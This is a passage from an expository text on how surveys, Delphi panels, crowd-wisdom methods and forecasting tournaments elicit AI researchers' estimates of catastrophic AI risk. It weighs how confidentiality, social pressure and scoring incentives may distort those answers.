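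AI Impacts found a similar pattern in its own survey. In 2023, 86 percent of respondents thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh of eleven scenarios by the share of respondents who considered it an extreme concern. Grace and colleagues noted that they could not tell whether respondents called a scenario concerning because they thought it likely or because it would be terrible.

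The technology site Cybernews found the same thing when it surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 38 percent thought the main danger of the next ten years was malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Another 28 percent chose economic and political effects, including the concentration of power in a few companies. Yet more than 40 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century. The participants had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that no journal had reviewed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With only 103 participants, each figure could easily be off by 9 or 10 points.

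The 3 percent figure suggests that most AI researchers spend little time thinking about extinction. That fits the AI Impacts finding that only a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and supports the suspicion that many of the others made up a probability on the spot. But social pressure may also affect answers to open questions more than answers to closed ones. A researcher who fears looking like a crank would find it less embarrassing to type "10" into a box already labelled "extinction" than to bring up extinction herself. In circles where extinction is the respectable worry, researchers might instead exaggerate their concern when answering an open question.

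Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers some evidence about how settled these beliefs are. In the survey, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as money and computing power. It is central to the usual argument that AI might turn against people. The least worried experts also tended to know the least about such concepts. Field took this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but people who find an argument implausible may not bother to learn its vocabulary. Like the 3 percent, the 78 percent is not a probability. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 can consistently believe that researchers should be concerned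 about it.

### The Delphi method

An organiser who wants considered answers can ask the same people more than once. In the *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, panellists first answer on their own. The organiser then shares an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and invites the panellists to revise their answers. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity lets panellists disagree with eminent colleagues without confronting them, and a good argument counts for as much from a junior panellist as from her boss.

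Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT-led study with 272 international experts. It was meant to establish which risks deserve priority, so its results are closer to the worries that O'Donovan and colleagues recorded than to the probabilities in the AI Impacts surveys. A risk can rank highly because it is likely, because it would be severe, or because nobody is dealing with it.

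Suppose five panellists first put the risk of extinction at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60 percent. After reading each other's reasons, they answer 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent. The median has doubled from 5 to 10 percent, and the extremes have moved closer together. The panellist who went from 60 to 40 percent may have found a flaw in her reasoning, or she may have disliked being so far from the others. Hiding names protects her from other people's disapproval, but she can still see that she disagrees with the group. An organiser interested in sincerity should therefore publish both the first and last rounds, since the first is better evidence of what panellists believed when they arrived and the last is better evidence of what they think after reflection.

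Delphi panels are usually confidential rather than anonymous, because the organiser needs to follow each person from one round to the next. Panellists may also choose to give up some privacy. The long, mostly alphabetical list of co-authors on the paper by Saeri and colleagues suggests that many of the experts agreed to be named as contributors. Being named need not reveal how an expert rated a particular risk, but it gives her some interest in the paper reaching conclusions she can defend to her colleagues.

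Delphi panels differ from forecasting panels mainly in that forecasting panels usually score their members for accuracy.

### More than one number

In a May 2026 brief, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, argued for using tools other than a single probability. The AI Impacts results support this argument in several ways.

The median hides wide disagreement. In the 2024 round, a quarter of researchers put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 1 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concluded that the field cannot agree on anything, so outsiders cannot rely on it as they would on an expert consensus. (Mechanize, a company that was hiring engineers, sponsored the post.) That conclusion is too strong if the question is whether to take the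 risk seriously, since even a 1 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment would be alarming. As one of Hanania's readers commented, a 2 percent chance and a 17 percent chance call for much the same response. But Hanania is right that quoting "10 percent" as the opinion of the field gives a false impression of agreement.

Similar estimates can also reflect different beliefs. Another reader pointed out that some optimists may be counting on governments to restrict AI. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 2 percent with strict regulation and 30 percent without it, and that strict regulation is 90 percent likely. Her overall estimate is 4.8 percent. A colleague who thinks the risk is 5 percent whatever governments do would give almost the same answer, but only the first researcher has a strong reason to support regulation. An organiser could distinguish between them by asking for the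 risk under each policy. Researchers might also answer this question more sincerely, because someone at an AI company may find it easier to say that AI would be dangerous without rules than that her employer's product is dangerous.

Surveys can also ask researchers what they want done. In 2023, 70 percent of respondents told AI Impacts that society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. They were more divided on which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with 35 percent choosing a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. Support for slowing down was much lower than the risk estimates alone might suggest, but 68 percent of respondents also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and many gave substantial chances to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. In the Cybernews survey three years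 later, nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 16 percent wanted a temporary halt, but the questions and participants differed, so it is hard to say how much opinion had changed.

Questions about policy make the political use of the answers obvious, so a respondent who wants to influence governments has an even clearer idea of what to say.

### From private answers to sincere ones

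Journalists and campaigners often treat confidential survey answers as what researchers really think. This is justified only if respondents believed the promise of confidentiality, did not want to influence the published results, and had a view to report. AI Impacts has some evidence on whether respondents had a view, because it asked how much thought they had given to the subject. It has much less evidence on the other two conditions.

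If fear of their employers led people in industry to understate risk, they might report lower risks than academics do. AI Impacts found medians of at least 5 percent in both groups. If junior researchers were afraid of looking foolish, their answers might differ from those of senior colleagues with secure jobs, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect. These results are mildly reassuring, but they would also appear if the groups being compared hid their views to the same extent, or if real differences of opinion canceled out the effects of fear.

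Comparing the surveys with public statements doesn't help much either. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly gave an estimate above 10 percent, which is close to the median confidential answer in 2024. But he is one safety researcher at one company, and most survey respondents have never published an estimate. A gap between named and confidential answers could result from privacy or from a difference in who was speaking, and a match could be a coincidence.

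AI Impacts has not randomly assigned some respondents to answer under their own names in any of its survey rounds, so the surveys cannot measure how confidentiality affected the answers. It could easily add such a group, since it already gives different respondents different versions of a question. A survey of 1,500 participants, split evenly between named and confidential answers, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points in the share who put the risk at 10 percent or more.

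Organisers who collect answers first and ask for permission to publish them afterwards could run an easier check, provided that participants did not know the request was coming. They could compare the average estimates of those who agreed and those who refused, without identifying anyone. If those who refused gave much higher or lower estimates, readers would know in which direction the published answers were skewed, but not whether anyone had changed an answer out of fear.

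## Asking AI researchers to predict their peers' answers

An organiser who asks researchers how worried they are can also ask how worried they think their colleagues are. Comparing these predictions with the colleagues' own answers measures pluralistic ignorance. The question can also let a nervous person voice her own view by attributing it to others. A researcher who would never write that AI could kill everyone may be willing to write that a third of her colleagues think so. The organiser can also look for answers that are more common than people predicted. The Bayesian truth serum (BTS) rewards such answers, and some researchers treat them as more likely to be true.

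Each use of these predictions requires a different assumption. Suppose 20 percent of researchers say they are worried, but their average prediction is that 40 percent will say so. Someone measuring pluralistic ignorance assumes the 20 percent figure is honest and concludes that researchers overestimate their colleagues' worry. Someone who thinks people reveal their own views when they predict other people's answers concludes that about 40 percent are worried and half of them hid it. Someone looking for answers that are more common than predicted trusts both figures and concludes that the unworried are probably right. The organiser cannot choose between these conclusions without other evidence.

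Concealment can also reverse the last conclusion. Suppose 40 percent of researchers are worried, and everyone predicts 30 percent. If all of them answer honestly, worry is more common than predicted, but if half of the worried researchers hide their view, only 20 percent report worry. Worry then looks less common than predicted, and the organiser will mistake their fear of speaking for evidence that AI is safe. Sceptics who hide their views would cause the opposite mistake.

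### The NLP Community Metasurvey

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues put both kinds of question to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They modelled their NLP Community Metasurvey on surveys of philosophers and reported it in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022).

Michael and colleagues reported only the answers of the 327 people, out of 480 who completed the survey, who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. These 327 made up about 5 percent of the 6,323 researchers who qualified. They were not a random sample, because the organisers had advertised on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference, and had emailed some prolific authors personally. Americans were overrepresented, making up 58 percent of respondents but 35 percent of the members of the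 field's professional association. Seventy-three percent of respondents were academics and 22 percent worked in industry.

The organisers promised respondents anonymity, but let them identify themselves at the end so that the team could check the results and ask follow-up questions. Those who did were no longer anonymous, but their answers were kept confidential. The others still gave their region, gender, type of employer, seniority and year of first publication, which together might identify some of them.

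Respondents said whether they agreed with 32 statements. They could not give a neutral answer, but they could call a question ill-posed or decline to answer. After each group of statements, they predicted what share of qualified researchers would agree, choosing from five ranges, each 20 percentage points wide. Michael and colleagues counted each prediction as the midpoint of its range, so even a prediction in the correct range could be off by up to 10 points. The figures below come from the revised version (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023).

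| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks should be a priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
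| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 77% | 61% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |
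| NLP research has been good for the world | 89% | 73% |

Respondents' average predictions of how many of their peers agreed with the statements about catastrophe and AGI were almost exactly right. The biggest error was about scaling, which means building larger models with more data and computing power. Respondents thought nearly half the field believed scaling would be enough, but only about one in six did.

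An average prediction can be accurate even when many individual predictions are far off. The average prediction about regulation was only six points too low, but 31 percent of respondents guessed that no more than a fifth of the field would support it. Even the most accurate group, people who were "slightly confident" in their predictions, missed by an average of 18.5 points. Those who were "completely confident" missed by an average of 20.9.

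It is also unclear what people meant by agreeing. Michael and colleagues told respondents to use their own definition of AGI. "Plausible" could mean anything from possible to likely. Some respondents said they would have agreed with the catastrophe statement if it had mentioned something less extreme than nuclear war, and others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all. Michael and colleagues suggested treating the answers as something between belief and *signalling*, because a respondent may agree with a statement to show which camp she belongs to.

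These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The survey ended about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by 2023 Michael and colleagues were warning that opinions might have changed.

### Surprisingly popular answers

The Metasurvey's organisers gave $10 to charity for each respondent regardless of their answers, so the payment did not reward honesty. But an outsider can still work out which answers were surprisingly common. On the statement about the Industrial Revolution, 73 percent agreed and the average prediction was 57 percent, so agreement was surprisingly common by 16 points. If the geometric mean of the predictions was close to the average, agreeing would have scored about 0.25 on the first term of the BTS formula and disagreeing about -0.47. On the catastrophe statement, disagreement was surprisingly common by one point, which is too small to interpret because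 the ranges alone can cause errors of 10 points.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes the *surprisingly popular* method, which selects whichever answer is more common than people predicted, even if most people reject it. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the method with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles. Most people say yes because most of Nevada is east of most of California, but Reno is about 86 miles west of Los Angeles. Suppose 30 percent of people know this and guess that only 15 percent of others do, while the remaining 70 percent answer yes and expect 90 percent of people to agree with them. The average prediction for the correct answer is then 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.5 percent. Its actual share is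 30 percent, so the method selects it.

The same reasoning could in theory settle whether AI is dangerous. Suppose everyone accepts that 40 percent of researchers would be worried if AI were dangerous, and 10 percent if it were safe. Nobody knows which is true, so everyone predicts a figure in between. If AI is dangerous, 40 percent will say they are worried, which is more than the average prediction, so the organiser can conclude that the worried minority is right. If AI is safe, only 10 percent will, which is less than predicted. With a large enough crowd, the method is certain to find the right answer even when experts are a minority, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024). But that guarantee requires people to answer honestly, and *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes the original method as one for people who do not answer strategically.

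Prelec and his co-authors tested the method on questions with known answers, including ones about state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of art at auction. The method produced 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting, according to MIT News. It also beat two ways of giving more weight to confident people, by similar margins.

Predicting the future was harder. Rutchick and colleagues ran three preregistered studies on predicting sports results and the 2018 American elections. The table shows the share of correct predictions, with the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight's share for comparison.

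| Who predicted what | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 216 football games | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Top scorers on a football quiz, same games | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Online workers, 110 election races | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Self-declared experts, same races | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| Top scorers on a politics quiz, same races | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
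| Mostly knowledgeable fans, 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

Among people who had proved their knowledge, the method beat majority voting by only 2.5 football games, 3.5 races and 6.5 basketball games (a tie counted as half), leads that chance could easily explain. Among people who merely called themselves experts on politics, it did worse than majority voting. Rutchick and colleagues also describe an earlier football study by Lee and colleagues, in which majority voting beat the method even among self-declared experts.

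These tests are a weak basis for using the method on AI risk. No quiz identifies people who are good at predicting human extinction, and a researcher who says she has thought a lot about AI risk is more like the self-declared political experts than the top scorers. People who know where Reno is also tend to know why others get it wrong, while those others don't suspect they are wrong. But in arguments about AI, both sides think they understand the other's mistake.

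The method also requires opinions to depend on the truth. If researchers' worry depended on their friends and employers, so that 40 percent would be worried whether or not AI was dangerous, a surprisingly high number of worried researchers would be evidence only about their social lives. In the abstract of *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec and his co-authors suggested using the method for one-off questions such as the merit of scientific work. Michael and colleagues were more cautious about their own results and warned against treating surprisingly popular answers as true.

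On most of the Metasurvey's questions, the surprisingly popular answer was also the majority's, so the method would not have changed the result. One exception was regulation, which most respondents opposed. Support was six points higher than predicted, so the method would have chosen regulation. A gap of six points between actual and predicted support does not seem like a good basis for government policy.

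### A survey with predictions in advance

In May 2021, a MIRI employee sent a short survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI. Forty-four replied. Respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. The median was 20 percent and the mean was about 30. They also estimated how likely the same loss of value was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median was 30 percent and the mean was about 40.

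Before publishing the results, the organiser described the survey on an online forum and invited readers to predict them. For the first question, one reader predicted a median of 6 percent and a mean of 14, and another predicted 10 and 18. A third expected averages of around 20 percent for both questions. All three predictions were too low. Three readers are a tiny sample, but the first explained his reasoning in enough detail to show where it went wrong.

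He expected MIRI staff to make up a quarter of respondents and to give a mean answer of 40 percent, and he expected everyone else to give a mean of 7 percent. Among respondents who named an employer, only 19 percent were MIRI staff, but their mean was 70 percent, and the mean for the others was nearly 19. If he had known those two means, his guess about the share of MIRI staff would have led him to predict about 31 percent, which was almost exactly right. He had a good enough idea of who would reply but badly underestimated how worried they were.

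The organiser had made the opposite mistake. In 2017, he had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a similar risk above 10 percent. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58 percent) did. Opinions may have changed in the four years before the survey, but working at the most worried of the five organisations may also have skewed his prediction.

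Readers may have guessed too low because they relied on published estimates, and worried people may have been reluctant to publish theirs. One commenter on the results had noticed that he gave unusually low probabilities when he thought a high one would put his listener off. But privacy alone does not explain the high answers, because another confidential survey of a similar group produced a median of 10 percent and a mean of 23, even though its question also covered deliberate misuse of AI. Only 2 percent of its respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. That survey also listed possible answers, fourteen of them below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low estimates seem normal. In the MIRI employee's survey, some respondents probably knew that the organiser was very worried, and may have raised their answers accordingly.

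### Why predictions miss

*False consensus* is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view. It might explain the low guess of the reader who predicted a median of 6 percent and whose own estimate was 4 percent. But the reader who predicted a median of 10 percent had an estimate of 20 percent, the same as the actual median. He had thought he was more worried than the typical respondent.

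False consensus also fails to explain the Metasurvey's largest error. Only 17 percent of respondents believed that scaling would solve everything, but the average prediction was 47 percent. Even if all the believers had chosen the top range, which counted as 90 percent, the other 83 percent of respondents must have predicted about 38 percent on average. People who rejected the idea thought, on average, that it was more than twice as popular as it was, which is the opposite of projecting their own view onto their colleagues.

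Some of them may have had no idea and chosen the middle range. Michael and colleagues noticed that their respondents rarely expected an issue to be less controversial than it was, as would happen if people guess around 50 percent when they are unsure. But guessing cannot explain every error. Sixty-one percent of respondents thought that ideas from linguistics or cognitive science would probably inspire at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030, yet the average prediction was 42 percent, which mistook a majority view for a minority one. Michael and colleagues suspected that enthusiasts for scaling were overrepresented in public discussion, and a vocal minority of this kind would explain both errors.

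A skewed sample could produce the same gaps, because respondents might have predicted the field correctly while being unusual themselves. The shortage of industry researchers is not enough to explain the gaps. Among academics, 82 percent thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 58 percent of people in industry. For the average prediction of 61 percent to be right, nearly nine-tenths of the field would have to work in industry. Even among industry researchers, 68 percent agreed that the field should draw more on other disciplines, while the average prediction was 53 percent. But 95 percent of qualified researchers did not take part, and they may have differed from respondents in ways that nobody measured.

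If worried researchers kept quiet at work but answered the survey candidly, more people should have agreed with the catastrophe statement than their colleagues predicted, and if sceptics kept quiet, fewer should have. The one-point gap shows no sign of either, although the two effects could have cancelled out, or people could have hidden their views from the survey as well. The 16-point gap on the Industrial Revolution statement looks more like concealment, since a serious scientist might have been embarrassed to make such a grand claim in 2022. But respondents also underestimated, by the same 16 points, agreement that NLP research had been good for the world, a view few NLP researchers would have been afraid to admit.

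## Forecasting panels and reciprocal scoring

Economists who forecast growth or inflation find out within a year or so whether they were right, and many publish under their own names, so their forecasts can be used to study how reputation distorts forecasting. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, argued that economists who agree completely may still publish different forecasts, because regular users check how accurate an economist usually is, but occasional users go to whoever did best last time.

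Suppose 100 economists all believe that next year's growth has a 50 percent chance of being 2 percent, a 25 percent chance of being 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of being 3 percent. If their employers care only about accuracy, all 100 will forecast 2 percent. But suppose their employers care only about publicity, which is split equally among the economists who forecast correctly. An economist who joins the other 99 at 2 percent has a 50 percent chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity, while one who forecasts 3 percent alone has a 25 percent chance of getting all of it. Economists will keep switching until 50 forecast 2 percent, 25 forecast 1 percent and 25 forecast 3 percent. A reader would infer from these forecasts that the economists disagree, even though they all hold the same beliefs.

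In an earlier draft, Laster and colleagues tested this idea on 1,197 forecasts that 129 firms gave to an American newsletter between 1976 and 1995. The newsletter's publisher honoured the most accurate forecaster at an annual dinner. Economists at industrial corporations, who mostly advise their own managers, differed from the average forecast by 0.37 percentage points. Independent forecasters, who need publicity to attract clients, differed from it by 0.82 points and made the largest errors. But the type of employer explained only 10 percent of the variation, and people with unusual opinions may be more likely to set up their own firms. Laster and colleagues found little sign that economists favoured outcomes that would benefit their own industry.

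They also described a "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the card files in which journalists kept phone numbers. Some forecasters may become known as permanent optimists or pessimists because journalists want somebody to call for an extreme view, whether or not it proves correct. This hypothesis fits AI risk better than the story about winning, because no journalist can check this year's estimates of extinction by 2100 any time soon. Journalists looking for extreme views would reward unusually low estimates as well as unusually high ones.

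*Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, Lamont studied 118 economists in *Business Week*'s survey from 1971 to 1992. With every ten years of experience, their forecasts of economic growth moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus, which was often only 2 or 3 percent.

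*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) reports results that contradict Lamont's finding, which had circulated for years before he published it. The paper uses a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and attributes the contradiction to a difference in method. One obvious difference is that *Business Week* printed forecasters' names, while the Philadelphia bank publishes individual forecasts under code numbers. If that explains the contradiction, established economists stand out only when readers can see who they are. But nobody randomly assigned economists to the two surveys, so other differences could also be responsible.

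Later studies also found economists moving away from the consensus. The organisers of an Israeli survey of companies' inflation forecasts controlled what participants learned about the consensus, which *Business Week* and the newsletter could not do. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* reports that these participants still tended to avoid it. *Biased surveys*, a set of slides on professional forecasters, estimates that their honest beliefs are 30 to 100 percent less spread out than the forecasts they post. That range is wide, and the estimate depends on a model of forecasters' motives.

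If AI researchers behave like Lamont's economists, eminent researchers will give the most extreme public estimates, both high and low, and junior researchers will sound more moderate than they are. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to confidential answers, which is consistent with a distortion that affects only public statements, but also with no distortion at all.

### How reciprocal scoring works

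A forecasting panel can ask its members to study a question for weeks, but the organiser still needs a way to reward good work when the answer lies decades away. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed the following procedure:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records on questions that have already been settled.
2. He divides them into two teams that do not communicate with each other.
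3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organiser pays her more the closer she comes, so she can collect as soon as both teams have finished.

Suppose the question is how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. A forecaster doesn't know what the other team will say, but she knows that its members are careful and have the same evidence. Her best guess of their answer is therefore the one she reaches herself after careful work.

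Lazy forecasters could also collect the money. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. Each can write zero without thinking, find a figure of 100 million in a quick search, or reach 500 million through serious modelling. If all three write zero, none of them gains by changing her answer. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the work, the other two must do it as well to win. This solution requires hard-working forecasters to expect each other to reach the same answer, but people who have studied AI risk for years have reached very different answers.

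In the mathematical model behind the scheme, a forecaster cares about being right and about winning the prize, so she reports a weighted average:

Report = (t × her own estimate + m × the forecast she expects from others) ÷ (t + m)

Here t is how much she cares about the truth and m is how much the prize is worth to her. If she expects the others to agree with her on average, she reports what she believes. Otherwise, a larger prize moves her report further from her belief and closer to what she expects the others to say. Suppose she believes the risk is 10 percent and expects the others to say 2 percent. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, she will report 6 percent. If she cares four times as much about the prize, she will report 3.6 percent. A sceptic who believes 1 percent and expects the others to say 20 percent would report 10.5 percent in the first case and 16.2 percent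 in the second.

Karger and colleagues recognised this problem and answered that a forecaster has no reason to expect bias from people with excellent records. However, forecasters earn those records on questions such as elections and economic output, so the records may not reassure somebody who thinks most forecasters overlook the dangers of AI, or exaggerate them.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages a forecaster from using information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues point out that large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that all of them will miss it. But an engineer at an AI company may have seen test results for an unreleased model that nobody outside the company can find. If those results raised her estimate from 2 to 10 percent, reciprocal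 scoring would still reward her for answering 2 percent. An anonymous survey would at least not give her that incentive.

Finally, two friends on different teams could agree on their answers and skip the work. Karger and colleagues suggest hiding who is on which team, adding more teams, and watching how forecasters reason.

### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions whose answers they could check at the end of the month. The questions covered subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather, the stock market and oil prices. They recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 1,284 after removing those who failed attention checks, rushed, or gave impossible answers. Everyone received $5.

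They randomly divided the participants into three groups. In the first, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the real outcomes won $100 each. In the second, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of *superforecasters*, people who were among the most accurate in an earlier tournament. In the control group, five people chosen at random won $100 each. The 17 superforecasters on the panel answered the same questions and competed for accuracy prizes.

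The table shows the median error in each group, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better. The control group's median is below zero because a minority of very poor forecasters raised its average error.

| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error of full range of estimates | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | -0.34 | -0.32 | 37 minutes |
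| Prizes for predicting outcomes | 423 | -0.53 | -0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Prizes for predicting superforecasters | 428 | -0.52 | -0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | -0.87 | -0.82 | 135 minutes |

People who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts did better than the control group on both measures. On best guesses, the main measure, they did about as well as people who predicted the outcomes directly. When Karger and colleagues also counted participants' high and low estimates for each question, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than direct prediction.

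Saying that reciprocal scoring works "about as well" as rewarding accuracy does not rule out a real difference. The group that predicted outcomes had a mean (rather than median) error 0.06 lower than the reciprocal scoring group's, with a margin of error of about 0.13, and only 0.18 lower than the control group's. Reciprocal scoring could therefore be just as good as rewarding accuracy, or it could lose much of the benefit.

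The trial also differed from the proposed procedure in that participants predicted the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, not each other's. The panel's members were competing to predict the real outcomes, so their prizes depended directly on accuracy, though the participants' did not. On a question about extinction, neither team would be rewarded for accuracy.

Nobody in the trial had a career or reputation that depended on the price of oil. The results show that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to make an effort, but they provide little evidence about whether it can motivate a nervous person to be honest.

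Karger and colleagues then used the procedure with two teams of about a dozen forecasters, all with excellent records. The forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under each of 13 policies, and the teams largely agreed on which policies would work best. Karger and colleagues thought the recommendations held up well in hindsight. The agreement itself is weak evidence, because the forecasters earned money for agreeing.

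### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed using reciprocal scoring for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival. They argued that even modest improvements in forecasting over the next one to five years could save a great many lives. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tried reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other threats, such as nuclear war. They first forecast alone, then joined teams, exchanged arguments and revised their estimates. The organisers also gave prizes for persuasive written reasons.

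For outcomes after 2030, each participant gave her own forecast and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Her reciprocal score depended on the accuracy of those predictions. Because the two answers were separate, a worried participant on a sceptical team could predict low figures from others and still give a high one herself, but her reciprocal score also did not depend on whether her own forecast was honest.

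The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The question counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. Months of argument did little to close the gap.

One explanation is that the two groups sincerely disagreed about how soon powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI, meaning AI that could fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent, which reduced the ratio between them from about nine to six. When the organisers instead described AI that made the world economy grow by more than 15 percent in a year, the experts' median was only three times the superforecasters'. Only about 23 experts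 answered these questions, but the results suggest that beliefs about AI progress accounted for some of the gap.

The groups also disagreed about whether AI could kill almost everyone. Sceptics argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down isolated tribes and people on remote islands, and that governments would fight back. Worried participants thought AI might design new pathogens, or gain control of important systems because people found it efficient to hand them over. These are ordinary disagreements about evidence, which one would expect if both groups were giving their sincere views.

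Social pressure could still have influenced both groups. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. Those experts might have found it awkward to give very low estimates. Superforecasters, who had built their reputations on sober judgment, might have been uncomfortable sounding alarmed. One participant, who put the risk at 22 percent, suspected that others had treated a published estimate of 10 percent as the "doomer" position and had not wanted to seem crazier than that.

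The gap between the groups looks more like disagreement than concealment. The participants had spent months hearing each other's reasons, and people who secretly agreed would have had little to argue about. But the tournament cannot show how much friends and colleagues had shaped each group's sincere beliefs. The organizers could have tested for concealment by having a random half of each group forecast under their own names.

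Participants with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Some people have taken this as a reason to trust the lower estimates, but the superforecasters' higher scores may have nothing to do with skill at predicting what AI will do. Their advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them had known for years. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts.

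Participants' effort also varied. One recalled that only about a third of his team joined the discussion, and another remembered people who rated an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050. The organisers closed the forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so participants made them before most people had used a chatbot. Superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and experts expected $65 million. By one estimate, GPT-4 cost about $60 million to train. That counts slightly in the experts' favour, though someone who forecasts training costs well may still be wrong about whether AI will kill people.

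### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI in repeated waves. Like a Delphi panel, it follows the same people over time, so its organisers can keep answers confidential but could not easily make them anonymous.

In the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Superforecasters were therefore no more sceptical than experts about smaller disasters, and the public expected less harm than either group.

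The Institute also asked about a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Participants considered two scenarios for 2030. In one, AI is only a capable assistant. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe in each scenario.

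| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures include disasters short of extinction, such as one that kills a billion people and leaves seven billion alive. Each figure also assumes a particular rate of progress, so none is an overall forecast. Suppose two experts both accept the table's figures for 2100 and consider only these two worlds. If one thinks rapid progress is 20 percent likely and the other thinks it is 80 percent likely, their overall estimates will be 3.6 and 8.4 percent. A survey that collected only overall estimates would make them seem to disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is.

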